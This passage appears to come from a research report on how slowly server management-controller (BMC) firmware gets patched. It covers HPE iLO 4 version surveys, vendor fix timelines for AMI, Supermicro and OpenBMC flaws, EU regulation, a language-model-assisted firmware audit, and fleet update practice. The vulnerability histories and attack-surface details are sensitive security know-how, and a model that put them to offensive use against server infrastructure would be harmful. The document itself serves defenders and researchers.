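The largest group, 39 percent, had the newest firmware that an iLO 4 can run. DIVD's case file gives 2.79 as the latest version in 2022, so HPE must have released 2.80, 2.81 and 2.82 that year or later. About half of the controllers, 343 of 694, ran one of these three versions. Nearly all the servers are Gen8 and Gen9 models, which HPE had replaced with Gen10 years before, so someone almost certainly installed the newer firmware as an update without changing the password printed on the label.

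The type of server helps explain this. Blades, thin servers that slide into a shared enclosure, made up 490 of the 694. According to Moore, administrators set up blade controllers through the enclosure, never one at a time. They may therefore have had no reason to use an individual controller's Administrator account or think about its password. Central management may also have made firmware updates easier. An auditor who checked only firmware versions would have passed 269 controllers that an intruder on the same network could log in to after a short password search.

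At the other extreme, 26 controllers ran version 2.40, which is older than the fix for CVE-2017-12542. They were still open to one of the best-known iLO flaws roughly nine years after it was fixed. The total number of vulnerable controllers is somewhat higher, because the last row of the table includes versions as old as 2.44.

The finding that 39 percent of these 694 controllers are up to date does not necessarily apply to all iLO 4 controllers. Moore selected them because their passwords were unchanged and, in most cases, easy to search for, and most are blades. The bias could go either way. Administrators who neglect passwords may neglect firmware too, in which case other controllers would be more current. But stand-alone servers would be less current if enclosures make updating easier. A version table for the other 7,147 iLO 4 controllers would settle the matter, but Moore does not give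 one.

### Hardware past end of support

Because 2.82 is the last iLO 4 firmware, a flaw found in it now may never get a fix. Of the 14,579 HPE controllers in Moore's data with a captured Administrator value, 7,816, or 54 percent, were iLO 4. The share among all HPE servers in use is probably lower, because Moore could capture a value only where IPMI was on, and operators of newer servers may be more likely to have turned it off.

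Old controllers can stay in service for a long time. The 651 first- and second-generation iLOs that Kopriva found online in 2022 were roughly a decade old or more, and the warning to response teams led to the removal of only 39. Owners have little reason to replace a working server because of its BMC, and administrators may not know that support for the BMC has ended.

Broader surveys of company equipment do not fill the gap. runZero's *Undead by design* examined millions of devices at hundreds of US enterprises and found that 8.56 percent ran an end-of-life operating system (coincidentally the same figure as the iLO 4 password rate). Security support had ended altogether for 5 percent of all devices. These figures concern operating systems, and a server can run a fully supported version of Linux even if its BMC will never receive another update.

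The security company Forescout ranks device types by average risk, using data from its customers' networks. Its *Riskiest Connected Devices in 2025* (2025) placed IPMI devices second among IT equipment, behind the appliances that distribute traffic between servers. They are absent from the top five in *The Riskiest Connected Devices in 2026* (2026), but this does not necessarily mean that BMCs became safer. Forescout changed its scoring and drew the later data from a single week in February, and a device type can also drop out because others became riskier. Forescout also reports in the 2026 edition that outdated or unsupported firmware is common on special-purpose devices and that their patches rarely install automatically, but it gives no figure for BMCs.

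### Why a snapshot does not measure patch latency

A single reading of firmware versions doesn't show when they were installed, whether the controllers are on a company network or the internet. Suppose a server maker releases a fix on 1 January, and a researcher checks 100 controllers on 1 July, 181 days later, and finds the fix on 60 of them. Installation lag for those 60 was between 0 and 181 days. For the other 40, it will be more than 181 days, if they get the fix at all. The result would be the same whether the operator updated 60 machines in the first week and then stopped, or updated ten machines a month.

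Moore's version table has the same limits. The 26 controllers on version 2.40 show a minimum lag of about nine years for the 2017 fix. The 269 on version 2.82 show only a maximum lag, which is the time since HPE released that version. Neither group gives an average lag, and the table does not include vendor lag.

Repeated readings of the same machines would narrow these ranges, and weekly readings would date each installation to within a week. The researcher would then compare those dates with the maker's release dates for each model. The researcher would also record machines that disappear separately, because counting them as patched would make operators seem to patch faster than they do. HPE controllers would be a practical place to start, because the serial number in their IPMI identifier would let a researcher follow a controller even if its address changed.

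*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) shows how much an estimate of patching can depend on how it counts machines that disappear. It tracked internet addresses running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computer, and compared their versions with the releases that fixed five flaws. Of the addresses that started with a version older than the fix, only 0.43 to 2.90 percent had upgraded by 13 February 2026, while 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses also appeared with versions that were already out of date. Servers with BMCs probably come and go less often than Ollama installations, so these rates do not apply to them. But a falling count of vulnerable iLO controllers, such as DIVD's, could also result more from disappearances than from upgrades.

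Operators can measure installation lag more easily than outsiders because they know which machines they own. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) measures the lag for network cards in one very large company's data centres. New firmware originally took over 60 days to reach 90 percent of the cards and more than 120 days to reach all of them. After the company built a system for targeted upgrades, a rollout took less than four weeks.

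No comparable series for BMCs appears to be public, although the data for one probably exist. Companies such as runZero and Forescout collect device records from their customers' networks, and server makers know when they released each firmware version. By combining these records and release dates, they could publish the installation lag for each model without naming any customer.

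## Vendor records: how long fixes take to be released

Vendor lag is easier to measure from outside than installation lag because server makers publish dated advisories about their firmware. The dates can still be uncertain. The year in a CVE number is a poor guide to when a flaw was disclosed, since companies often reserve numbers months in advance. CVE-2024-54085, the login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, became public only in March 2025. An advisory may also come out weeks before the fixed firmware does. Some fixes fail, and in those cases the lag should be measured to the release of a fix that works.

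### The AMI login bypass

AMI released its patches to server makers on 11 March 2025, and vendor lag for this flaw starts on that day. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in products from three makers. It tested firmware for HPE's Cray XD670 GPU server on real hardware and in emulation, tested an ASUS server's firmware only in emulation, and found the faulty code in an ASRock Rack device without running it. Eclypsium expected many more products to be affected, because over a dozen manufacturers use AMI's code.

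HPE and Lenovo had issued advisories by the time Eclypsium published its findings later in March. ASUS followed with fixed firmware for several boards, which BleepingComputer reported in April. NetApp, a storage vendor, issued an advisory whose number contains the date 28 March 2025. NVD, NIST's vulnerability database, links to that advisory and lists at least nine affected NetApp models.

| Company | First dated sign of a fix or notice | Days after 11 March 2025 |
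|---|---|---|
| AMI | Patches for server makers, 11 March | 0 |
| NetApp | Advisory, 28 March | 17 |
| HPE | Advisory for the Cray XD670, by the end of March | 20 at most |
| Lenovo | Advisory, by the end of March | 20 at most |
| ASUS | Fixed firmware for several boards, by the end of April | 50 at most |

NetApp's 17 days is the time it took to issue a notice, which may have come before any fixed firmware. ASRock Rack and NVIDIA were not on Eclypsium's list of available patches, although runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* includes NVIDIA among the companies with MegaRAC in their products. Supermicro is not on runZero's list and probably had nothing to fix, since its BMC firmware came from a different supplier, ATEN.

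Twenty days is quick for firmware, but HPE and Lenovo may have had a head start. The flaw's 2024 CVE number suggests that AMI knew of it by the end of that year, at least 70 days before it released the patches. If AMI warned its customers then, they could have begun merging and testing early. Vendor lag leaves out this private work, so it understates how long a maker needs to produce a fix.

In March Eclypsium knew of no attacks, but it warned that an exploit would be easy to write because AMI's firmware files are not encrypted. Its report included a working demonstration. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 25 June, 106 days after AMI released its patches. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Attacks must have started before the listing, because CISA checks the evidence before it adds an entry. Any maker that took longer than 106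 days to release a fix therefore left its customers without one while attackers were using the flaw.

CISA gave federal agencies until 16 July to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, to stop using the product. An agency with a slow supplier could therefore have had to disconnect controllers that it was willing to patch.

AMI had fixed a very similar login bypass, CVE-2023-34329, less than two years earlier. Versions 12.4 and 13.2 contained that fix, but the 2025 flaw affects everything before 12.7 and 13.5. Eclypsium concluded that the first patch worked, but could not determine whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or from a change elsewhere in the code. An operator who installed the 2023 fix on the day of disclosure, 20 July, still had a controller that outsiders could get into without a password, and AMI released its next patch 600 days later.

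### Supermicro's check on update files

A BMC is supposed to accept new firmware only if the maker has signed it. On some Supermicro boards, the controller did not fully validate update files, so someone with administrator access could install altered firmware that still passed the signature check. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes to correct this. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) describes the fixes from the perspective of Binarly, the firmware security company that bypassed the first two.

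| Date | Flaw | Board examined | Firmware with the fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | 01.06.17 | Binarly bypassed it |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | 01.07.09 | Binarly bypassed it |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | 01.05.02 | Binarly bypassed it |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | 01.08.08 | No bypass found |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | 01.06.10 | No bypass found |

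The dates are disclosure dates, except in the last two rows, which give patch dates. A working fix took about a year from the first disclosure for the X12STW-F, and about four months for the X13SEM-F, whose version of the problem became public in September 2025. A database that treats each CVE number as a separate flaw would give very different results. If Supermicro released each patch on the day it disclosed the flaw, such a database would list a vendor lag of zero for all five rows, even though the controllers accepted altered firmware throughout.

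The second fix for the X12STW-F removed checks that the first had added. Supermicro seems to have responded to each demonstration in turn, without a settled design for the whole check.

Ivanov considers the January 2026 fixes effective but has two reservations. First, Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, so its older, vulnerable firmware still carries a valid signature. The new versions block the older firmware only because their checks happen to reject its file layout. Replacing the keys would block it directly. Second, the X13SEM-F's original check ran in a protected environment, separate from the controller's main operating system, but Supermicro put the new checks in the main system. An attacker who already has full control of that system could potentially bypass them. Binarly sells software that detects such flaws, and Ivanov examined only two boards, but Binarly published its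 test files, so other researchers can check the findings.

This kind of flaw matters more for a governance agent than its severity score indicates, because an operator already has the administrator login needed to exploit it. The operator could have replaced the firmware, along with any agent in it, at any time during that year.

### The lighttpd flaw

Many BMCs serve their web pages with lighttpd, a small open-source web server. In August 2018 its developers released version 1.4.51, which fixed a memory error. They did not request a CVE number or publish a security notice, so the change looked like ordinary maintenance. AMI's developers missed the fix and kept an older version in MegaRAC, which went into servers sold by Intel and Lenovo.

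Binarly drew attention to the flaw in April 2024, five years and eight months after the fix. It found the old code in Intel firmware from as late as February 2023. Intel and Lenovo replied that the affected models had reached end of support and would get no update. The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2018-25103, only after Binarly's report.

The error was less serious than AMI's login bypass. It let an outsider read parts of the web server's memory, which could help with another attack but would not give control of the machine. The delay is remarkable because a free, public fix already existed, and AMI and the server makers only had to move to a newer version of lighttpd.

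Vendor lag, as defined earlier, is a poor measure for this case. Measuring from Binarly's report in 2024, when the models were already out of support, leaves out the years when Intel and Lenovo could have fixed the flaw. Measuring from August 2018 would include those years. Hardly anyone knew then that the change concerned security, but an attacker who read the project's code history could have known. For silent fixes, it is more informative to measure from the date of the upstream correction, meaning the one in the original project's code.

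### OpenBMC in 2026

On 15 September 2026 Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges. They were found in the audit behind Moore's August talks. By 5 December, any server maker that had not released corrected firmware had a vendor lag of at least 81 days. The disclosure is too recent to show how long the slowest makers will take.

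Another set of OpenBMC flaws, from earlier in the year, has a fuller public history. The pseudonymous researcher binreaper (2026) audited bmcweb, OpenBMC's web server, and reported four flaws to the project on 23 February. Three let an attacker disable the management interface without logging in. The fourth weakened an optional certificate-based login.

Within three days, one of the project's developers had proposed fixes for two of the flaws. One fix replaced only seven lines of code. Both stayed in private review until 21 April, 57 days after the report, when the maintainers merged them a minute apart. They published an advisory for only one. The other two flaws, including the one binreaper considers the most severe, were still open in mid-May. Someone reading the code history could easily have thought the certificate flaw was fixed, because the developers had changed the function containing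 it on 10 April for a different reason.

The published advisory had no CVE number. On 14 May binreaper asked the maintainers to request one, after finding no record of the flaw in NVD, other public vulnerability databases or the security trackers of the main Linux distributions. A maintainer replied within 90 minutes that there would be no number and that the fix was already public.

binreaper had also written to Intel, whose download site still offered server firmware from January 2026 that contained the faulty code. Intel's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, first marked the report as pending, with a possible reward of $15,000. Five hours later it closed the report as out of scope, on the ground that the flaw belonged to an open-source project. By then only three weeks had passed since the upstream fix, which is not long for BMC firmware. The worrying part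 is that Intel referred the researcher back to a project that had already done its work and had no control over Intel's firmware.

This is one party's account, although much of it rests on dated, public code changes that anyone can check. binreaper attributes the problem to a process in which nobody was responsible for notifying downstream companies, and does not blame the maintainers, whose security team is unpaid.

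IBM may have handled one of the same flaws much faster. Its *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-7254 covers a flaw that let an outsider disable an OpenBMC web service without logging in, and directs owners of IBM Power servers to firmware FW1110.20. According to MITRE's *Open BMC Denial of Service* (2026), IBM reserved the CVE number on 27 April, six days after the bmcweb fixes, and published the record on 27 May. IBM does not mention bmcweb or binreaper, so this is probably, but not certainly, the same flaw. If so, IBM gave public notice 36 days after the upstream fix and assigned a CVE number itself when the project would not.

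In July IBM announced that FW1110.20, the version that had just fixed the web service, let a user with read-only rights become an administrator. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7868* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, dates this flaw to 28 July, 62 days after the May record. IBM fixed it in FW1110.30, which also stopped the controller from writing certain passwords into a log, according to a separate IBM bulletin. An older firmware series needed attention again because of a flaw in its update process, which Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists as published on 19 August. Even when a vendor releases fixes promptly, an operator may have to install new firmware every month or two.

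### Where the time goes

A maker can't fix a flaw until it knows which of its products contain it. Large server makers and cloud companies were still working this out when Eclypsium published the earlier AMI login bypass in July 2023, according to its *Lights Out Forever* report. Customers may not know which products are affected either. Cloudflare had to ask its manufacturer Quanta whether the firmware on some of its servers already contained the fixes for a group of BMC flaws. Some versions did not, so Cloudflare had to wait for a patch, test it and install it.

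It is hard to determine how long fixes take to be released because each maker works from its own adapted copy of shared code, such as AMI's MegaRAC. runZero lists 15 companies whose products contained MegaRAC in December 2022, from chip designers such as AMD and Ampere to server makers such as Inspur and Tyan. A company that took its copy several years ago and has changed it since cannot simply replace it with AMI's latest version. Its engineers have to move the fix into the older code by hand, and the surrounding functions may work differently there. AMI has the same problem with the components it includes in MegaRAC, which is how an outdated version of the lighttpd web server remained in it.

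The vendor then has to test the new firmware, which takes more work when more models are affected. In 2024 Supermicro announced CVE-2024-36435, a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 that could let an outsider run programs on the controller without logging in. It affected boards in seven product families, as well as a module for managing blade enclosures. runZero's *Latest Supermicro BMC vulnerabilities* reported that Supermicro was still testing the new firmware when it made the flaw public and could offer only advice on safer settings in the meantime, so vendor lag was positive for every affected board.

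Silent fixes also cause delay, because nobody downstream knows there is anything to install. Most companies look for new flaws by CVE number, so they miss flaws that were fixed without one. Those flaws also cannot be added to the KEV catalogue. In a podcast about the AMI listing, Eclypsium staff said that CISA requires a CVE number and, in most cases, an available patch for a listing. Attackers could therefore use a silently fixed flaw for years without triggering a federal deadline.

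Once a maker ends support for a server model, it never releases the firmware fixes that are still outstanding. Makers decide when to stop issuing firmware based on sales and the cost of keeping old test equipment, largely regardless of how many of the servers are still running. Intel and Lenovo could have fixed lighttpd with a routine update a few years earlier, but by 2024 they no longer had a release process for the affected models.

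New servers may arrive without fixes that their maker has already released. Eclypsium warns that new equipment nearly always ships with old firmware, and advises buyers to check for missing fixes on delivery. A company filling a new data centre with GPU servers may therefore start with thousands of controllers that already need an update.

### Fast fixes and famous cases

An average vendor lag calculated from these cases would be far too high, because people write about a flaw when it is severe, when attackers use it or when the vendor handles it badly. A routine fix that ships on the day of disclosure gets a short bulletin that few people read. The Supermicro and lighttpd cases are well known because the fixes took so long.

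There is some evidence of faster releases. HPE and Lenovo published advisories within 20 days of AMI's patches, and IBM's bulletins suggest that it ships corrected firmware regularly. OpenBMC can also produce patches quickly. When heise online's *Server maintenance* reported a critical OpenBMC flaw, CVE-2024-41660, a patch was already available, although each server maker still had to adopt it. Supermicro had already released new firmware when Rapid7 published a set of flaws in its web interface on 6 November 2013, 76 days after Rapid7's disclosure timeline began on 22 August. The new version removed many of the unsafe functions that Rapid7 had criticised, though Rapid7 had not reviewed all of the code.

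Companies that write their own BMC firmware have an advantage because they don't have to wait for a supplier and can usually choose when to announce a flaw. Cisco disclosed five flaws in its own controller in two advisories, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*. One flaw, rated 9.8 for severity, let an outsider change an administrator's password. But Supermicro was also responsible for its own update check and needed three attempts to fix it.

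A fair estimate of vendor lag would start from a complete list, such as every BMC advisory that one maker issued over five years, and record when the fix for each affected model was released. It would count models with no fix as still waiting, because leaving them out would make a maker look faster the more products it abandoned. Until someone does this, the cases support a range but not an average. Vendor lag can be zero or a few weeks when supplier and maker coordinate, or about a year when the first fixes fail, and models that are out of support may never get a fix.

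### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, makers of ordinary commercial servers had few legal duties to fix firmware. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, introduces such duties for nearly all products with digital elements sold in the EU, and it applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reporting duties cover products already on the market, including servers bought years ago.

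From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates, usually free of charge, throughout a product's support period. That period must be at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Manufacturers must also keep a list of the software components in each product and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must report it to the component's maintainer.

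Several of these rules address the causes of vendor lag. A component list would have made the outdated lighttpd easier to find, and a maker could no longer treat an upstream flaw in its firmware as someone else's responsibility. But the Act does not say how many days a maker has to release a fix, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "without delay" means for a firmware update that needs testing on dozens of boards. Five years of support is also shorter than the working life of many servers.

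The repair rules generally will not cover hardware that manufacturers place on the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it later. Most of the GPU servers that AI companies are installing in 2026 will therefore depend on whatever support their makers choose to offer or their buyers have negotiated.

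## Laboratory audits: how many flaws remain in current firmware

Even a controller with the newest firmware becomes unpatched the day a researcher publishes a new flaw in it. How often that happens depends on how many undiscovered flaws the firmware contains and how quickly people find them. The best evidence on both comes from laboratory audits, in which researchers take firmware apart and test it.

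Auditors have a lot of code to check. Binarly (2026) found that the boot loader, kernel and libraries of a BMC contain about a third more code than a default build of the Linux kernel. Researchers had also neglected the code that handles IPMI. Moore lists only one published flaw in that code between 2013 and the 2026 audit. Google researchers reported the flaw, which was in OpenBMC, in 2021, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.

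### How Moore's audit worked

In July 2026 Moore used language models to search 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors for flaws. Moore first unpacked the firmware with ordinary tools and no secret keys, recovering a complete file system from 168 of the 374 files. Moore then ran the programs through a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, and had the models look for flaws in the result. The next pass was an attempt to refute each suspected flaw, and it eliminated most of them.

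Moore tested the surviving leads in emulation, in which an ordinary computer imitates the controller's hardware. Moore ran individual programs from 69 firmware images this way and started six complete images, from four vendors, on an emulated AST2600 chip. Those six yielded two login bypasses. HPE's iLO firmware uses an unusual operating system that would not start in the emulator, so Moore tested it on real servers. The hardware tests covered nine servers from only two vendors, so for most vendors a "confirmed" finding rests only on the code or on emulation.

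The models processed about 38 billion tokens, or word fragments. They generated only 161 million of these, and the rest was stored text that they reread. Large-scale measurement of devices used half of the total, exploit development used 6 percent, and unpacking and analysis used 5 percent.

By 11 July the audit had raised 620 leads. Moore set aside 210, mostly because they concerned default passwords, shared keys or flaws that were already public. Two days later Moore was tracking 313 items, of which 273 were still blocked, presumably because there was no device or firmware image to test. The audit ended with 123 confirmed findings. These counts come from different dates, so they cannot be subtracted from one another. Because so many items were blocked, 123 is probably a minimum.

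The audit also produced 396 write-ups of failed experiments. In one, Moore had suspected that a controller's web session identifiers were predictable, but they came from a hardware random number generator. Moore's slides list five such mistakes. Three had become draft advisories before the error was discovered, and two had gone to a vendor, with caveats. Fuzzing, which bombards a program with malformed input, produced no crashes.

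The audit was also poor at finding known flaws in third-party components, such as the lighttpd flaw. The code review found none, while a separate set of tools flagged nine possible flaws, seven of them of this kind.

### Eight models on one module

Moore also gave eight language models the same piece of iLO 4's IPMI code and compared their reports with a list of twelve entries, each checked line by line against the decompiled code. All eight models found the same six entries. Seven found two more, five found another, three found an error in length arithmetic, and only one found each of the last two. Some models overstated a problem or described a safety check that the code did not contain.

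The models made 72 of a possible 96 detections, or 75 percent, which probably overstates their ability. One of the six entries that every model found was the password-disclosure weakness in the IPMI standard, which has been public since 2013 and which they could have recognised without analysing the code. Moore used agreement between models to filter out false leads. This saves work, but applying the rule strictly would have discarded the two flaws that only one model found. Those two flaws also suggest that other models, or the same models run again, would find more.

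### What the audit found

Moore rated nine of the 123 findings as critical, 14 as high, and the other 100 as medium, low or informational. The findings cover 31 vendors, with 12 each for Dell and H3C, nine each for Supermicro and Huawei, and eight for HPE. Not all of them concern BMCs, because the audit also covered equipment such as serial console servers and power strips. The counts cannot be used to rank the vendors by security, since Moore could examine some firmware much more thoroughly than the rest.

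The flaws fall into seven classes:

- confusion about the state of a login in IPMI
- validation that the client can control
- command injection
- built-in keys and passwords
- errors in length arithmetic
- denial of service
- injection in newer management interfaces such as Redfish

Most of the flaws found can be exploited only with a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, give an attacker administrator access without one. Moore also found the same check missing from three IPMI implementations. Because separate teams had made the same mistake, replacing one maker's controller with another's may not remove it.

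The audit does not give the number of flaws in each maker's latest release. The 282 versions covered old products such as iLO 4 and current ones such as Dell's iDRAC10 and Supermicro's X14 boards. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors and reserved a CVE number for each. At the DEF CON conference in August, Moore left out the part of the talk on individual flaws because vendors were still working on disclosure.

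### Open devices before and after the new flaws

Moore's estimates of how many devices an intruder could easily take over rose sharply once they included the new flaws. Moore presented one set of results at the Black Hat conference and another at DEF CON a few days later.

| Talk | Devices | Known weaknesses only | With the new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat | Public internet | 2.0% | 22.9% |
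| Black Hat | Internal networks | 8.3% | 29.2% |
| DEF CON | Public internet | 8% | 21% |
| DEF CON | Internal networks | 12% | 30% |

The Black Hat figures are counts of devices that an intruder could take over without any credential. The count for devices on the internet rose from 2,481 to 28,785, although nothing on the devices had changed and the newly counted ones had always been open to attack.

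Moore notes on the slide that the DEF CON figures also include default and weak passwords, which explains their higher starting points. This may also be why the internal result with the new flaws barely differs between the talks, if many devices with weak passwords also had one of the new flaws. It can't explain why the internet result is lower at DEF CON, since a broader definition should only add devices. The two talks must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the sample or in which flaws Moore counted. Neither set includes every device that discloses a password-derived value.

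Moore's internet percentages again include decoys. Without them, the Black Hat internet figures are roughly 2.5 percent before and 29 percent after, and the second nearly matches the internal rate. Survivor bias may explain the match, since it cannot remove devices whose flaws nobody knows about yet. The match could also be a coincidence, because the two kinds of network have different equipment.

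Operators could still protect these devices without new firmware. Moore recommends turning IPMI off and using only Redfish, which avoids most of the vulnerable code, and giving each controller its own network segment. Unlike patching, this isolation also works against undisclosed flaws.

### NVIDIA's audit of AMI firmware

NVIDIA audited AMI's firmware because its own servers depend on BMC code from outside vendors. The NVIDIA team presented the work in 2023, according to Moore's list of earlier research. Like Moore, the team had no source code and worked from a firmware image. It reported 18 flaws to AMI, ranging from poor handling of credentials to memory errors, and wrote working exploits for nine of them. One gave control of the BMC without a login. The team also used the BMC to take over the server's operating system.

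The firmware lacked several protections that are standard on ordinary computers, such as randomising the location of programs in memory and stopping the processor from running data as code. These protections do not remove flaws, but they make many memory errors much harder to exploit, including undiscovered ones. Adding them would reduce the damage from future disclosures but would do little against login errors such as CVE-2024-54085.

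NVIDIA published its own CVE numbers in parallel with AMI's to warn customers sooner. Its audit did not find every flaw in AMI's code. Eclypsium disclosed another login bypass in 2025, and runZero (2026) names MegaRAC among the implementations affected by the latest findings. So far, successive audits have kept finding new flaws, whereas they should mostly rediscover the same ones if few remained.

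Companies that run AI data centres have also begun to look for flaws. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the security team of CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, with finding a high-severity command injection flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware. An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit it, but a data centre operator already has them.

### More flaws, found faster

Moore's audit was part of a general rise in the discovery of software flaws. Monthly disclosures across all kinds of software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). Google's researchers attribute part of the increase to AI. If BMC firmware follows the same trend, operators will have to install updates more often to stay current.

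Attackers can also use AI to study patches. Comparing the code before and after a patch shows what the maker changed, which often reveals the flaw. In November Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits (Laurente-Ticong, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, 2026). This technique suits BMC firmware because ordinary tools can unpack much of it. Because server makers share code, the first to release a fix for a MegaRAC flaw also shows attackers where to look in the products of every maker that has not yet released one.

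Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched may not protect systems for long. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. The August announcement of the BMC research was a substantial hint by that standard, because it named the affected implementations and the talks identified the IPMI login as a weak point. There is no public evidence that anyone used the hint this way.

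### From disclosure to attack

Estimates of the time from disclosure to attack vary widely, largely because they cover different flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, added to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7 looked only at the 43 severe flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter. It found an average of three days, with 71 percent of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

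*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before the patch came out. A few flaws that spies exploited in secret for months could lower this mean considerably.

Defenders are slow by any of these measures. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covers a Moody's study in which the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit was 87 days. CISA's newer guidance for federal agencies, BOD 26-04, asks for patches within as little as three days in the most urgent cases. In 2025, CISA allowed three weeks for the AMI flaw.

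None of these statistics is specific to BMCs, and attacks on controllers may well come later than average. The AMI flaw, for example, took 106 days to reach CISA's catalogue. Attackers often have easier targets, such as websites and the security appliances at the edge of a company's network. But NVIDIA notes that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring, so victims could easily miss an attack. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

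### What defenders gain

Attacks have not yet risen as fast as discoveries of flaws. In VulnCheck's data, published flaws grew by 45 percent from the previous half-year, but exploited flaws grew by only 10 percent. Of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity concludes that, for now, access to advanced models probably helps defenders more than attackers. Rapid7 likewise found that AI played an operational part in only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked. These figures are early, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

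Google uses AI tools called Big Sleep and CodeMender to find and fix software flaws, according to Google Cloud. Server makers could do the same with BMC firmware before each release, and any flaw they removed before anyone published it would have no patch latency. They would have an advantage over Moore because they own the source code and have test machines for every model.

Fixing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. The AI developer Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them. Garrity treats the gap as a sign of hype. It could also mean that maintainers cannot check and repair flaws as fast as an AI model can report them. For controllers past end of support, faster discovery mostly helps attackers, who can keep searching firmware that the maker no longer repairs.

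## How operators of large fleets install updates

Once a server maker releases fixed firmware, how soon it is installed depends on the operator. An administrator can update a single controller from a web page in under an hour. A company with tens of thousands of servers has to automate the job, do most of it while the servers are in use, and assume that some updates will fail. Companies that have written about this explain their methods well but publish almost nothing about how long the updates take.

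### From a new release to the last server

The operator first needs an inventory of its server models and the firmware on each controller. Cloudflare had to ask Quanta which firmware versions contained certain fixes, then asked its other manufacturers the same question. Cloudflare also logs every login, power change and firmware update on its controllers, and reported no sign of malicious activity. An operator without such records would have to survey its servers before it could start patching. runZero recommends a formal patching process that covers every BMC vendor an operator uses.

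Next the operator tries the new firmware on a few machines and, if they keep working, moves on to larger groups. The fullest public account of this stage on AI hardware comes from Meta (2024), which then ran dozens of GPU clusters and planned to reach 600,000 GPUs within a year. Meta uses what it calls maintenance trains, in which it takes a small group of servers out of production, applies all pending upgrades, returns the servers to work and moves on to the next group. It adds new upgrades to the train already running and guarantees that each train will reach every server within a set time, which it does not disclose. Slow upgrades may take more than one full pass through the servers.

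BMC firmware updates share these visits with a lot of other work. Meta updates more than 50 components and runs over 30 kinds of maintenance operation, and its post does not single out the BMC. Because upgrades overlap, servers in one cluster can run different firmware for a while. Meta accepts this for low-level components, whose updates can take hours or need a restart, but keeps the software inside each AI job identical on every machine. Its scheduling program, OpsPlanner, puts conflicting operations in order and checks that a server has the upgrades it needs before it returns to service.

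At Meta, an upgrade has to pass through several phases before it reaches the whole fleet, and the system automatically drops one that keeps failing. The train stops if too many servers are out of action and the spare capacity runs out. Stopping protects the company's services, but every server the train has not yet reached keeps its old firmware until engineers find the fault. Meta can run an emergency train for urgent fixes.

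### What an update demands of an NVIDIA system

The work on a single machine is easier to study because NVIDIA publishes the procedure for its DGX servers. *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX H100 and H200 (November 2026 version) tells operators to stop all GPU activity first, including the command that displays GPU status. User jobs, diagnostics and monitoring must stay off during the update, because a heavy load can disrupt it and leave a component unusable. NVIDIA allows about 90 minutes for the main boards and another 30 for the network cards.

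The BMC accounts for only part of this. In the sample output from NVIDIA's *Updating the BMC*, writing new BMC firmware took 36 minutes and 11 seconds. The new version takes effect only after a reset or power cycle, and NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* gives a different requirement for this step for each group of components.

| Component | What activates the new firmware |
|---|---|
| BMC | Restarting the BMC alone |
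| BIOS, PCIe switches and retimers, GPU board | Switching the whole server off and on |
| Root-of-trust chips and programmable logic on the boards | Cutting mains power to the server |

The root-of-trust chips check other firmware before it runs. To cut the mains power, someone has to unplug every power supply or switch them off through a remotely controlled power strip. The full procedure for the H100 specifies five to six minutes without power so that the remaining charge drains.

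According to the table, an operator could install an urgent BMC fix without restarting the server, but NVIDIA's documents are not fully consistent on this. *Updating the BMC*, which uses a firmware package from December 2023, adds a reboot of the whole system after the BMC restarts. The warning against running jobs during an update also has no exception for BMC-only updates. A cautious operator will therefore probably wait until the server is idle, even if the BMC fix would not interrupt a job.

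The controller also keeps two copies of its firmware, and the operator has to issue a separate command to copy the new version over the old one. If the operator skips this step, the flawed version stays on the controller, which could run it again if the first copy fails.

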